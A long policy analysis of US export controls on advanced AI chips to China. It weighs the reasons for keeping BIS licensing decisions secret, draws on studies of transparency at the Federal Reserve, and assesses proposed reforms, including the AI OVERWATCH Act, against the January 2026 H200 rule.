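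The same problem affects a larger study by Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026). *Throwing sand in the chips* compares exports of restricted products to China with exports of the same products elsewhere and of unrestricted products to China. After the American controls, other countries' sales of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66 percent on average, which the paper attributes to China reacting to the possibility of tighter limits. But the increase became clear only after about eight months and then lasted, whereas a rush before a deadline should fade. Chinese factories were probably also replacing American suppliers and expanding.

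Secrecy often fails to prevent stockpiling. Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies began buying extra high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, in early 2024, according to the Taipei Times (2024). The press reported months later that a new American package of export controls was coming. In the first quarter of 2025, Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips ahead of a possible ban (Liu, in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*). They had begun preparing the year before, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*. Sources told Fortune (2025) that the demand came mainly from the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, so fear of a ban may explain only part of it.

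Hiding a rule's date helps even when buyers expect the rule. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge on the H20 suggests that the sudden cutoff in April 2025 stopped many deliveries.

This surprise causes problems for companies, which told GAO that they couldn't warn BIS about unintended consequences before the rules took effect. Some stopped exporting until they understood what the rules required. BIS did consult an advisory committee with industry members beforehand, so it can get some outside advice without alerting every buyer.

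BIS also accepts the risk of stockpiling when it has other priorities. It extended the suspension of its affiliates rule to a fixed date, which told the affected companies how long they could count on buying freely.

### Reasons could expose intelligence

If BIS said it had refused a license because the buyer secretly supplied a weapons laboratory, the buyer would start looking for the informant or the tapped phone. Even brief reasons can reveal more when read together. A smuggler who could read a year of refusals would learn which of its front companies American officials had spotted and, more usefully, which they had missed.

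The public can't easily test the argument that secrecy protects sources, because officials can't describe the sources they have protected. The best support for it is the April 2026 ruling in the Yangtze Memory case, where a judge accepted the argument after BIS explained more fully why it was keeping information secret.

But officials can often give a reason without revealing the evidence for it, as they did when they told Nvidia about the supercomputer risk. Their joint statement on Megaspeed also disclosed parts of an open criminal case. Much of what readers would want to know about the H200 rule, such as why BIS capped sales at 50 percent, probably has little to do with spying. When the evidence is sensitive, cleared auditors and members of Congress can still read it.

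### Applications contain business secrets

A license application can reveal what a chip company charges, who its customers are, how many chips they want and what a new product can do. A rival could use this information to undercut the company's prices or approach its customers.

Publishing only totals doesn't fully keep each company's figures private, because so few companies sell advanced chips. If Nvidia and AMD were the only applicants and BIS published the total it had approved for China, each could subtract its own number and learn the other's.

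The license tables that a House committee released in November 2026 disclosed more than totals, but it is too early to know whether they hurt either company. Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China, so the release may never provide a clear test of whether such disclosures harm companies.

BIS could black out prices and designs, and names and quantities become less sensitive as newer chips replace older ones. Companies also publicize some sales, as Nvidia did with its sale to Humain in Saudi Arabia. Most importantly, the government's own reasoning isn't a business secret, so BIS can explain why it considers a military risk acceptable without revealing a chip's price.

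### Governments bargain over controls

Allied governments might not negotiate over export controls if the United States published every offer, because their leaders risk retaliation from China and complaints from their own companies. The United States needs its allies to adopt similar limits, as Japan and the Netherlands did in 2023, because American controls work poorly if other countries sell China the same goods. In the study by Bonnet and colleagues, the European Union's exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose 139 percent after the American controls, and Japan's rose 65 percent.

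News of talks can also make buyers rush to place orders. A source told the South China Morning Post that Chinese buyers placed unusually large orders in Japan before Tokyo had officially begun work on its controls, partly because they feared new limits. The newspaper cautioned that there was little hard data at the time.

Secrecy matters in talks with China too. If Chinese negotiators knew which controls the administration was willing to give up, they could hold out for all of them.

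These reasons for privacy are good during negotiations but weaker once a deal is done. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke publicly about the magnet deal soon after the H20 reversal. Details of old talks could still show China how far American negotiators might go next time, so some delay in releasing them is reasonable. But the public has a strong interest in knowing whether officials relaxed a security control because the danger had fallen or because they got something in return.

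The argument about allies also depends on officials talking to them. Several people told Bloomberg, in a story republished by Transport Topics, that the BIS office that worked with allies on export controls had no staff left by spring 2026. Other officials may have taken over some of its work.

### Officials speak more freely in private

Officials who expect the public to read their words may stop asking basic questions, trying out half-formed ideas or disagreeing with their superiors. For example, a Defense Department engineer with doubts about a chip sale might keep quiet. According to Transport Topics, career staff warned Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler that the affiliates rule would be hard to carry out, though a person familiar with BIS's operations disputed this. Confidentiality is meant to encourage such warnings, but it also keeps outsiders from learning whether staff gave one in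 this case.

The best evidence on candor comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, as Congress put pressure on the Fed, most of them learned that written transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay and later did the same for new ones. Chairman Alan Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Because the change surprised most members, researchers could compare how they spoke before and after it.

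*Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) found that committee members became less willing to voice disagreement about current interest rates and the likely direction of future policy. The version published in 2008 covered 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997. The finding supports Greenspan's warning, but a drop in dissent doesn't by itself show that the committee made worse decisions.

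Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for benefits as well. They used software to count words and identify topics in the transcripts from roughly the same years. In the part of each meeting where members debated what to do, the average member made 16 percent fewer statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions after the change. But members spoke 30 percent more words and used 45 percent more numbers. They seem to have read out longer prepared remarks and argued less.

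A simple comparison of before and after can mislead, because the economy changed and the Fed began lightly editing its transcripts. The researchers therefore also compared newer members with veterans. Newer members have more of a reputation to build, so publicity should affect them more. In simplified form, the calculation was:

Extra effect on newer members = change among newer members − change among veterans

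Comparing newer members with veterans cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. In the policy debate, newer members cut back their questions much more than veterans did and became more likely to go along with Greenspan. But in the earlier part of the meeting, where members presented their views of the economy, newer members used more numbers and raised a wider range of topics, apparently because they had prepared more. Their colleagues, especially Greenspan, also took up their topics more often. Hansen and colleagues concluded that better preparation probably helped at least as much as conformity hurt, though they did not claim that interest rate policy improved.

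The newest study is more favorable to publicity. In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) examined 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008 and also found less disagreement after the change. They built a statistical model of what members knew, what policies they preferred and how much they cared about their reputations. In this model, publicity made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall, although their recommendations improved in recessions and got worse in booms. Members who wanted to look competent and unbiased hid their personal leanings, and the benefit of this outweighed the harm from conformity. But nobody can directly observe which recommendation was right, so the result depends on the model.

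These findings apply only partly to export licensing. A BIS licensing officer might have more to fear from publicity than a Fed governor, who has a 14-year term and whose words stay private for five years. The officer works for political appointees who may want a particular sale to go ahead, and an angry company could complain about the officer by name.

On the other hand, export licensing depends less on candid debate than the Fed's interest rate decisions do, and a department that recommends denying a license must already give reasons. Licensing also involves individual applicants, and a license can be worth billions of dollars to a chip company. Publishing the deliberations might help an officer resist pressure from such a company, since the record would show who had objected.

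The Fed also published what each person said, nearly word for word. The studies therefore give BIS a good reason not to publish transcripts of its Operating Committee, where departments argue over disputed licenses. They show much less about the effect of publishing BIS's final reasons or a department's position without naming individuals.

Fed members changed how they spoke even though their words would stay private for five years, so leaving out names might protect candor better than delaying publication. Hansen and colleagues also point to a compromise at the Bank of England. In 2015, the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the day when its rate-setters read prepared statements, after an eight-year delay, but not of the previous day's open debate. BIS could similarly release written recommendations and keep committee discussions closed. Officials might then move sensitive arguments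 into unrecorded phone calls.

### More procedure could slow licenses

Writing public reasons or adding a reviewer could lengthen the waits for licenses, which chip companies already complain about. Licenses to export chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics. That is twice the 38-day average for fiscal 2023, but the older figure covers all products, so waits for chips may not have doubled.

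BIS was publishing almost nothing about individual licenses, so openness did not cause these delays. Early in 2025, BIS told licensing officers to suspend all processing, and the pause lasted months, according to a person familiar with the matter and photos of an officer's operating procedures. Staff losses and closer review by senior officials may have added to the waits, though the person familiar with BIS's operations denied that closer review had caused a backlog. That person partly blamed the government shutdown for the year's drop in processed licenses, but the shutdown began in October, after the period covered by the industry's figures.

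How much time openness would cost depends on what BIS had to do. If an officer spent half an hour writing a public summary of each of the roughly 30,500 applications BIS received in 2025, the work would take:

30,500 × 0.5 hours = 15,250 hours

The work would take about eight full-time staff, though summarizing only AI chip licenses would take far less. An outside review before BIS issued a license would add days to each case, while a review afterward would not delay the export.

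### What each reason can justify

| Reason | What it can justify | Does it apply when BIS loosens a control? |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling | Secrecy until a rule takes effect | No |
| Intelligence | Permanent secrecy for some sources and methods; redaction of the rest | Yes for evidence about a buyer, but rarely for the general policy |
| Business secrets | Redacting prices and designs; delaying names and quantities | Yes |
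| Diplomacy | Secrecy during talks and some delay afterward | Yes, until the deal is done |
| Candor | Withholding officials' names and open discussions, perhaps permanently | Yes, but not for the final reasons |
| Speed | Keeping extra steps short, but not secrecy itself | Less, because a delay costs sales rather than security |

Permanent secrecy makes the most sense for intelligence sources, because a person who helped the United States decades ago may still be in danger. The need for candor could justify keeping some discussions secret permanently, but the Fed studies don't show that officials need that much protection to speak openly.

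The case for secrecy can be much weaker when BIS loosens a control, as it did with the H200 rule. Chinese companies had no reason to rush their orders before the rule, since BIS would probably have refused the licenses. Once they could get licenses, they might have hurried to buy in case the policy changed again, but publishing BIS's reasons would not have added much to that rush. The policy was also already public, because President Trump had announced it 38 days before BIS published the rule. BIS could have asked for comments during that time, though it might have needed a few more weeks to answer them.

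Mistakes are also harder to fix when BIS loosens a control. It can lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary, but it can't easily get chips back from China. That is a good reason for BIS to explain, before the chips leave, why it decided to allow the sales.

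## Which reforms are proposed, and what would each have changed?

Several proposed reforms would have made the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explain more before it loosened controls on H200 sales to China. They range from a published statement of reasons to a vote in Congress on every sale. Only a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. It would require the Commerce Department to give Congress certain assurances before licensing chips for China. The H200 rule of January 2026 is a good test for these reforms because it loosened a control, took effect the day BIS published it and omitted most of the reasoning behind it.

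### A statement of reasons

Lawmakers have mostly sought explanations by complaining about particular decisions. Representative Gregory Meeks objected to private letters, and Senator Elizabeth Warren raised a press release with the Government Accountability Office (GAO). A general requirement, which would be easy to write, could make BIS publish its reasons whenever it greatly eased exports of advanced chips to a country under a US arms embargo.

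The law would need to list the questions BIS had to answer. Otherwise, BIS could simply repeat that the sales support American leadership in AI. For the H200 rule, the obvious questions were what had changed about the military risk, where the limits of 21,000 and 50 percent came from, and whether any reviewing department had objected. BIS could have answered all three without revealing a company's prices or an informant's name.

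A statement published with the rule on January 15 would have come too late to influence it. If the law had required 30 days' notice, BIS could have kept the January 15 date only by publishing by December 16, eight days after President Trump's announcement. Anyone could then have sent objections to BIS or to a member of Congress, though the president could still have gone ahead.

The weakness is that BIS would be defending its own decisions, and nobody could sue if the defense were poor. But auditors could check what BIS did against what it wrote. For example, if BIS had written that it would inspect a certain share of Chinese data centers, the inspector general could later count the visits.

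### License totals

Dan Quayle's old proposal in the House would still work as a model. It called for disclosing what each license covered, but not the names or the price, six months after approval. Under that rule, the figures for approvals from December 2025 through May 2026 would have come out between June and November 2026. The public would have had the first numbers about five months before the House Foreign Affairs Committee released its tables on November 19.

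The United States already publishes a yearly report on its security reviews of foreign purchases of American businesses, which are also confidential. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of departments led by the Treasury, conducts these reviews and can recommend that the president block a purchase. The law keeps companies' filings secret but requires a public version of the committee's annual report to Congress. That version gives the number of filings, investigations and withdrawals, with breakdowns by industry and by the buyer's country. The committee counted 325 filings for 2024.

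The investment report names no ordinary case and gives no reasons for individual decisions, so a chip report modeled on it would add only modest transparency. The 2024 figures did not appear until the summer of 2025, and a chip report on the same schedule would have described the 2026 approvals in mid-2027. Britain does better, publishing regular statistics on how many export licenses, including those for dual-use goods, it granted, refused and revoked for each destination.

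Without official figures, outsiders had to guess how many chips the H200 rule would let through. In March 2026, Khawam (2026) wrote in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that the 50 percent cap would allow nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make that year. BIS turned out to have approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD together. The match may be partly luck, because the cap applies to each chip separately, but the guess was close enough to be a basis for debate. With an official total, critics would have known whether they were arguing about the right quantity.

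Nvidia and AMD could still work out each other's figures from a total, but a six-month delay would make that less harmful. The work would be light, since BIS evidently already had tables showing buyers, quantities and each application's status.

### A log of contacts with companies

American Oversight is using records requests to try to reconstruct a log that officials could have kept from the start. In many Federal Communications Commission proceedings, for example, anyone who lobbies the decision makers in person must file a summary of what they said within two business days, and the commission posts it online.

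A similar rule for chip exports would have covered the contacts between BIS and Nvidia over the H200 licenses in early 2026. The public might have learned within days that Nvidia was sending BIS Chinese buyers' edits to the draft license conditions, instead of learning it in December from Tim Teter's sworn interview. Other chipmakers, cloud companies and security experts could have offered their own edits before the conditions were final.

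The most important conversation, Jensen Huang's meeting with Trump days before the H200 announcement, would be harder to cover because a president would probably resist a law that made him log his own meetings. Congress could instead require any company with a pending chip license application to report its executives' contacts with all officials, including the president, whether or not those executives counted as lobbyists. The Supreme Court upheld compulsory disclosure by lobbyists in 1954, so this version has a better chance in court, though a company could still argue that it burdens the right to petition the government.

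A log would also miss pressure that never goes through an official. In January 2026, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act within two days in very similar posts, two of which had the same typo. According to Khawam, the publication Model Republic found that several of the accounts had ties to a public relations firm but did not identify who had paid for the campaign. Representative Brian Mast, the bill's sponsor, blamed Huang and his "paid minions". Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

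### How Congress reviews arms sales

Mast modeled his bill on the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Under that act, the government must notify Congress before it approves a major weapons sale, usually 30 days ahead, or 15 days for sales to NATO members and some other allies. Congress can stop the sale by passing a joint resolution in that time. The president can waive the waiting period by declaring an emergency.

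Members of Congress have introduced about 300 of these resolutions, according to Khawam, and none has blocked a sale. The president can veto them, and Congress has never overridden such a veto. In 1986, the Senate fell one vote short of stopping a missile sale to Saudi Arabia. In 2019, Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

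But the formal vote is only the last step. The State Department first shows a planned sale to the committees in confidence, typically for 20 to 40 days, and their staff can ask for classified briefings. If a committee's chair or senior minority member objects, the department generally holds back the formal notice until they agree. Even the failed vote of 1986 changed the deal, because President Reagan dropped the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles to save the rest of the package.

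This custom depends on the administration's goodwill. In February 2025, the administration ignored a committee hold and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel, and the committee had no legal way to enforce the hold. Khawam doubts that the custom would carry over to chips, because the administration opposed the policy behind Mast's bill. That doubt seems well founded, since officials who avoided the ordinary process for other chip decisions would have little reason to add a voluntary one.

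The law also requires the government to publish the unclassified text of each formal notice of an arms sale in the Federal Register, so readers can usually see the buyer, the equipment and the estimated value while Congress can still act.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), dates from December 18, 2025, ten days after Trump announced the H200 policy. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the bill covered data-center chips at least as capable as Nvidia's H20. A chip could be covered because of its memory or interconnect bandwidth alone. BIS had used these measures in its private H20 notice, so the bill would have put a similar standard into published law.

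At least 30 days before approving a license for China, Russia or four other countries, BIS would have had to send two committees a copy of the application, the quantity, the buyer and the conditions. It would also have had to certify three things and supply the analysis behind each:

- It could verify that the buyer did not and would not support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern.
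- The sale would not reduce the supply of chips for Americans.
- The sale would not harm the American advantage in installed computing power.

The last of these would have been awkward for H200 sales. Suppose the United States had 10 units of computing power and China had 2. Under the 50 percent cap, 2 units sold to Americans permit 1 sale to China:

Before: 10 − 2 = 8 units ahead, and 10 ÷ 2 = 5 times as much

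After: 12 − 3 = 9 units ahead, and 12 ÷ 3 = 4 times as much

The American lead grows on one measure and shrinks on the other. If the American sales would have happened anyway, the lead would have been 10 units without the Chinese sale, so the sale reduces it on both measures. BIS could have certified or refused the same license depending on which measure it chose, which is why the bill's demand for the underlying analysis mattered.

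Mast's bill would also have required a strategy that assessed the main argument for selling chips to China. The director of national intelligence would have had to judge whether China would slow its work on its own chips if it could buy American ones. BIS would have had to deny all covered licenses until 14 days after Congress received the strategy.

Congress would have had little time to act on a particular license. Both chambers would have had to pass a resolution, and probably override a veto, within the 30 days. The Constitution gives a president 10 days, not counting Sundays, to decide on a bill, which would have left Congress less than three weeks. The House would also have given a resolution priority only after a committee approved it.

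Like the arms sale law, the bill would have imposed a waiting period, but it would not have required the notice to be published. The committees would have received a license application, which the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) keeps confidential unless a committee votes to release it. A resolution to block a sale would presumably have had to identify the sale, making some details public, but without a resolution the public might have seen nothing.

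The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a tougher version on January 21, 2026, by 42 votes to 2. It kept the 30-day review for H200-class chips but banned anything much more powerful, such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, with no emergency waiver. It also set a stricter limit for chips that came on the market after January 1, 2026, so that Nvidia could not design a new product to fit just under the limit for older chips.

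The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* lists American Compass, a conservative think tank, and Americans for Responsible Innovation among the bill's supporters. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied "Correct" to a post that called the bill an assault on presidential authority. Huang publicly opposed the bill. In November, Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that lawmakers should leave such measures out of the defense bill to avoid harming the chip industry. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing had already denounced the chip measures in July as a threat to global supply chains.

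The constitutional objection is weak. The Constitution lets Congress regulate foreign commerce, and the president's power over chip exports comes mostly from laws that Congress passed. Congress has also taken such power back, in a 1998 law that moved commercial satellites from Commerce's control to the stricter arms export system after worries about technology reaching China. That precedent also supports the industry's complaint, because American satellite makers blamed the change for lost business, and Congress relaxed it in a law passed at the end of 2012.

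Khawam objects instead that a ban written into law can outlast the threat that justified it, whereas a review process can adapt. He would rather have extended the arms sale model to the most powerful chips, with informal holds and no emergency waiver, though he concedes that this needs an administration willing to cooperate.

Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticized the H200 approvals, argued that no policy of selling AI chips to China could be permissive, enforceable and safe at the same time, so the only sensible choice was to sell none. If he is right, a better procedure for H200 licenses would mostly improve the records of approvals that should not have been granted.

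### What reached the defense bill

Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren introduced a Senate version on April 30, 2026, with two more senators from each party. It combined certifications with 30 days' notice to Congress, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supported it. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add the measure to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

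Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a defense bill would give Congress power over advanced chip exports. The bill also includes chip-tracking requirements and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Negotiators released the text on December 8, and the House could vote on it as early as that week.

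The ban on the most advanced chips would last at least 18 months under the final terms Banks described in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026). Before licensing weaker chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not undermine American supply, divert factory capacity, break existing limits on buyers and uses, or give unauthorized parties remote access. Banks's list of key provisions does not include a vote to block a sale.

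| Version | Sales of H200-class chips | More powerful chips | Fast-track vote to block a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, December 2025 | License details, certifications and analysis go to Congress 30 days ahead | Treated the same way | Yes |
| House committee, January 2026 | 30 days' notice, or 60 during the summer recess | Banned, with no waiver | Yes |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | Certifications and 30 days' notice | Banned | Not in FDD Action's summary |
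| Defense bill, December 2026 | Certifications before approval | Banned for at least 18 months | Not in Banks's list |

If the vote is gone, that may make little practical difference, since a president could have vetoed the resolution anyway. Losing a waiting period would matter more. Under the first version, if BIS had been ready to approve a license on February 1, 2026, it could not have issued it until March 3, and members of Congress could have used that month to question the sale in public.

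The certifications on Banks's list also look much easier to give. The H200 rule already included similar conditions on American supply, factory capacity, customer screening and remote users. Banks says the act would write the H200 rule's controls into law. If this version had been in force in January 2026, the administration could probably have issued much the same rule.

It would still have helped in one way, by requiring Commerce, and not just the exporter, to vouch for the sale. An official who had to do that would have had more reason to ask why Nvidia rated the risk of diversion as low in every application.

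### Approval by Congress for each shipment

Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi proposed a stricter bill in August 2025. According to Congress.wiki, it would block any shipment of advanced chips to China unless Commerce approved it after a security review and Congress then passed a joint resolution allowing it. The bill would make narrow exceptions, such as for humanitarian uses and American embassies. For each approved shipment, Commerce would report the chip, the Chinese recipient, the planned use and its reasons for approving it.

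Krishnamoorthi's bill would solve the veto problem by requiring Congress to approve a sale. The president would need a majority in both chambers, whereas under a disapproval law he needs only one-third of one chamber to sustain his veto and protect the sale. Either chamber could therefore stop a sale by doing nothing. Of the proposals here, this bill would most clearly have stopped the H200 sales, or at least made Congress share responsibility for them.

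Requiring Congress to approve each license would be close to a ban, because Congress could not realistically vote separately on the 100 extra applications a year that BIS expected. It passed fewer than 300 laws of any kind in 2023 and 2024 combined. Requiring approval for a general policy, such as the H200 rule, would be more workable, because Congress would vote once and BIS would handle the individual licenses.

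### A standing audit

A regular audit would take place without a member of Congress having to request it. Congress required such audits in the defense law for fiscal year 2000, which it passed after a House committee reported on China's efforts to obtain American military technology. Each year through 2007, the inspectors general of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State had to review how the government controlled technology transfers to countries of concern. They consulted the CIA and the FBI. A later amendment also required them to report whether agencies had carried out earlier recommendations.

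The inspectors general reviewed a different subject each year, including the licensing agencies' computer systems in 2002, enforcement in 2003 and exports to China in 2006. They found that the departments' licensing systems were poorly connected, and GAO was still describing this problem in 2025. Commerce's inspector general concluded in its part of the China review that controls on dual-use exports needed strengthening.

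The 2004 review by Commerce's inspector general prompted a public debate, but BIS did not have to accept its recommendations. The review found that the rules might not stop foreign citizens inside the United States from gaining access to sensitive controlled technology. One of its recommendations was to consider a person's country of birth as well as their current citizenship. BIS asked for public comments on the idea in 2005, then dropped it in 2006 after universities and companies objected.

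Reviving the mandate would fix a gap, since one inspector general can't easily see what happened in other departments. A joint team could compare Defense's recommendation on an H200 license with Commerce's decision. But reviews under the old law were due each March 30, so the first with enough time to cover the H200 rule would have been due in March 2027. The inspectors general would also have had to choose that subject. Congress could solve both problems by requiring a review within, say, six months of any major loosening of the controls.

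The independence of inspectors general is a bigger problem than it was in 2000. In January 2025 Trump removed those at Defense, State and Energy, among others, and Commerce still has no Senate-confirmed inspector general. GAO would be harder for a president to pressure than an inspector general.

In 2024, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended outside reviews of chipmakers, not of BIS. An outside reviewer might have questioned Nvidia's low-risk ratings before BIS relied on them. Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies called for a single congressional investigation into how many chips had reached Chinese subsidiaries abroad. Such an investigation could measure past damage faster than a new audit program, but it would not cover future decisions.

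### A technical panel

The H200 rule already uses independent testing, but only to confirm a chip's performance. No outside expert had to check the harder claims, such as whether BIS could tell if a Chinese buyer let the military use its chips. After the rule came out, Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that its certifications faced "significant verification challenges", according to Khawam.

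A panel of scientists with security clearances could have examined such claims beforehand. One model is JASON, an independent group that has advised the Defense Department on technical questions since 1960. The panel could have estimated how much H200 sales would add to China's training capacity and assessed whether inspectors could detect diversion. BIS could have published an unclassified summary.

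The panel would need members who don't work for Nvidia, AMD or their competitors, which is difficult in a field where companies employ so many of the experts. The panel also couldn't decide the policy. Scientists might agree that 900,000 chips would greatly help Chinese AI companies and still disagree about whether dependence on American chips was worth it. Mast's original bill allowed for such disagreement by letting the director of national intelligence send Congress an alternative assessment.

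### Restored court review

Congress could amend ECRA so that the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on lawsuits apply to BIS, while still letting BIS skip public comment before issuing rules. A judge could then ask whether BIS had considered the important evidence and explained its choice. BIS would have had trouble showing this for the H200 rule, because the rule's text barely discusses the military risk that had led BIS to refuse such sales before.

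Foreign investment law shows that courts can play a limited part in security decisions. In 2012, President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The law barred courts from reviewing his decision, and the D.C. Circuit did not reassess his view of the danger. But it ruled in 2014 that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it, because the order took away its property.

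For chip exports, though, court review would mostly help companies that BIS had restricted. A Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List could challenge the evidence against it, as Xiaomi did with the Defense Department's list, but the H200 rule would still have had no obvious plaintiff. Congress could give American chip buyers a right to sue if exports delayed their orders, but they would be suing to protect their own supply, and many depend on Nvidia. Restoring court review without addressing standing could therefore push BIS toward looser controls, since it would risk a lawsuit only over strict ones.

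### The H200 rule under each reform

The table assumes that each reform was already law in December 2025 and that the administration otherwise behaved as it did.

| Reform | What the public would have seen, and when | Who could have objected | Could the president have gone ahead? | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons, 30 days ahead | Risk assessment in outline and basis for the limits, by December 16, 2025 | Anyone | Yes | A few weeks | BIS grades its own work |
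| License totals after six months | Chips approved by destination and use, from June 2026 | Anyone, but after approval | Yes | Little staff time; some risk to business secrets | Gives no reasons |
| Contact log | Nvidia's talks with BIS, within days | Rivals and outside experts, while conditions were in draft | Yes | Paperwork for officials and companies | Might miss the president's own meetings |
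| Notice and a disapproval vote (first House bill) | Possibly nothing unless a committee published it or members proposed a resolution | Congress, for 30 days per license | Yes, unless two-thirds of both chambers overrode a veto | At least a month per license | No duty to publish |
| Certifications (defense bill, as Banks describes it) | Possibly nothing | Members of Congress, informally | Yes | Some official time | Mostly repeats conditions already in the rule |
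| Approval by Congress for each shipment | A public vote before any chips left | Either chamber, by not voting | No | Long delays; close to a ban | Too many licenses for Congress to handle |
| Yearly joint audit | How departments handled the licenses, around March 2027 | Auditors, after the fact | Yes | Staff at four or more offices | Late, and says little about the policy itself |
| Technical panel | Summary of the military and technical risks, before the rule if the law required it | Panel members | Yes | Weeks or months | Hard to find experts with no stake |
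| Court review | BIS's supporting records, months after the rule | Only someone the rule had harmed | Yes, unless a judge stopped the rule | Lawsuits against restrictions as well | Probably no plaintiff |

A 30-day notice, or even a three-month technical review, would have delayed few deliveries, though the administration might argue otherwise. In July 2026, six months after the rule, Kessler told Congress that very few chips had shipped. Most of those would have left after the review was over.
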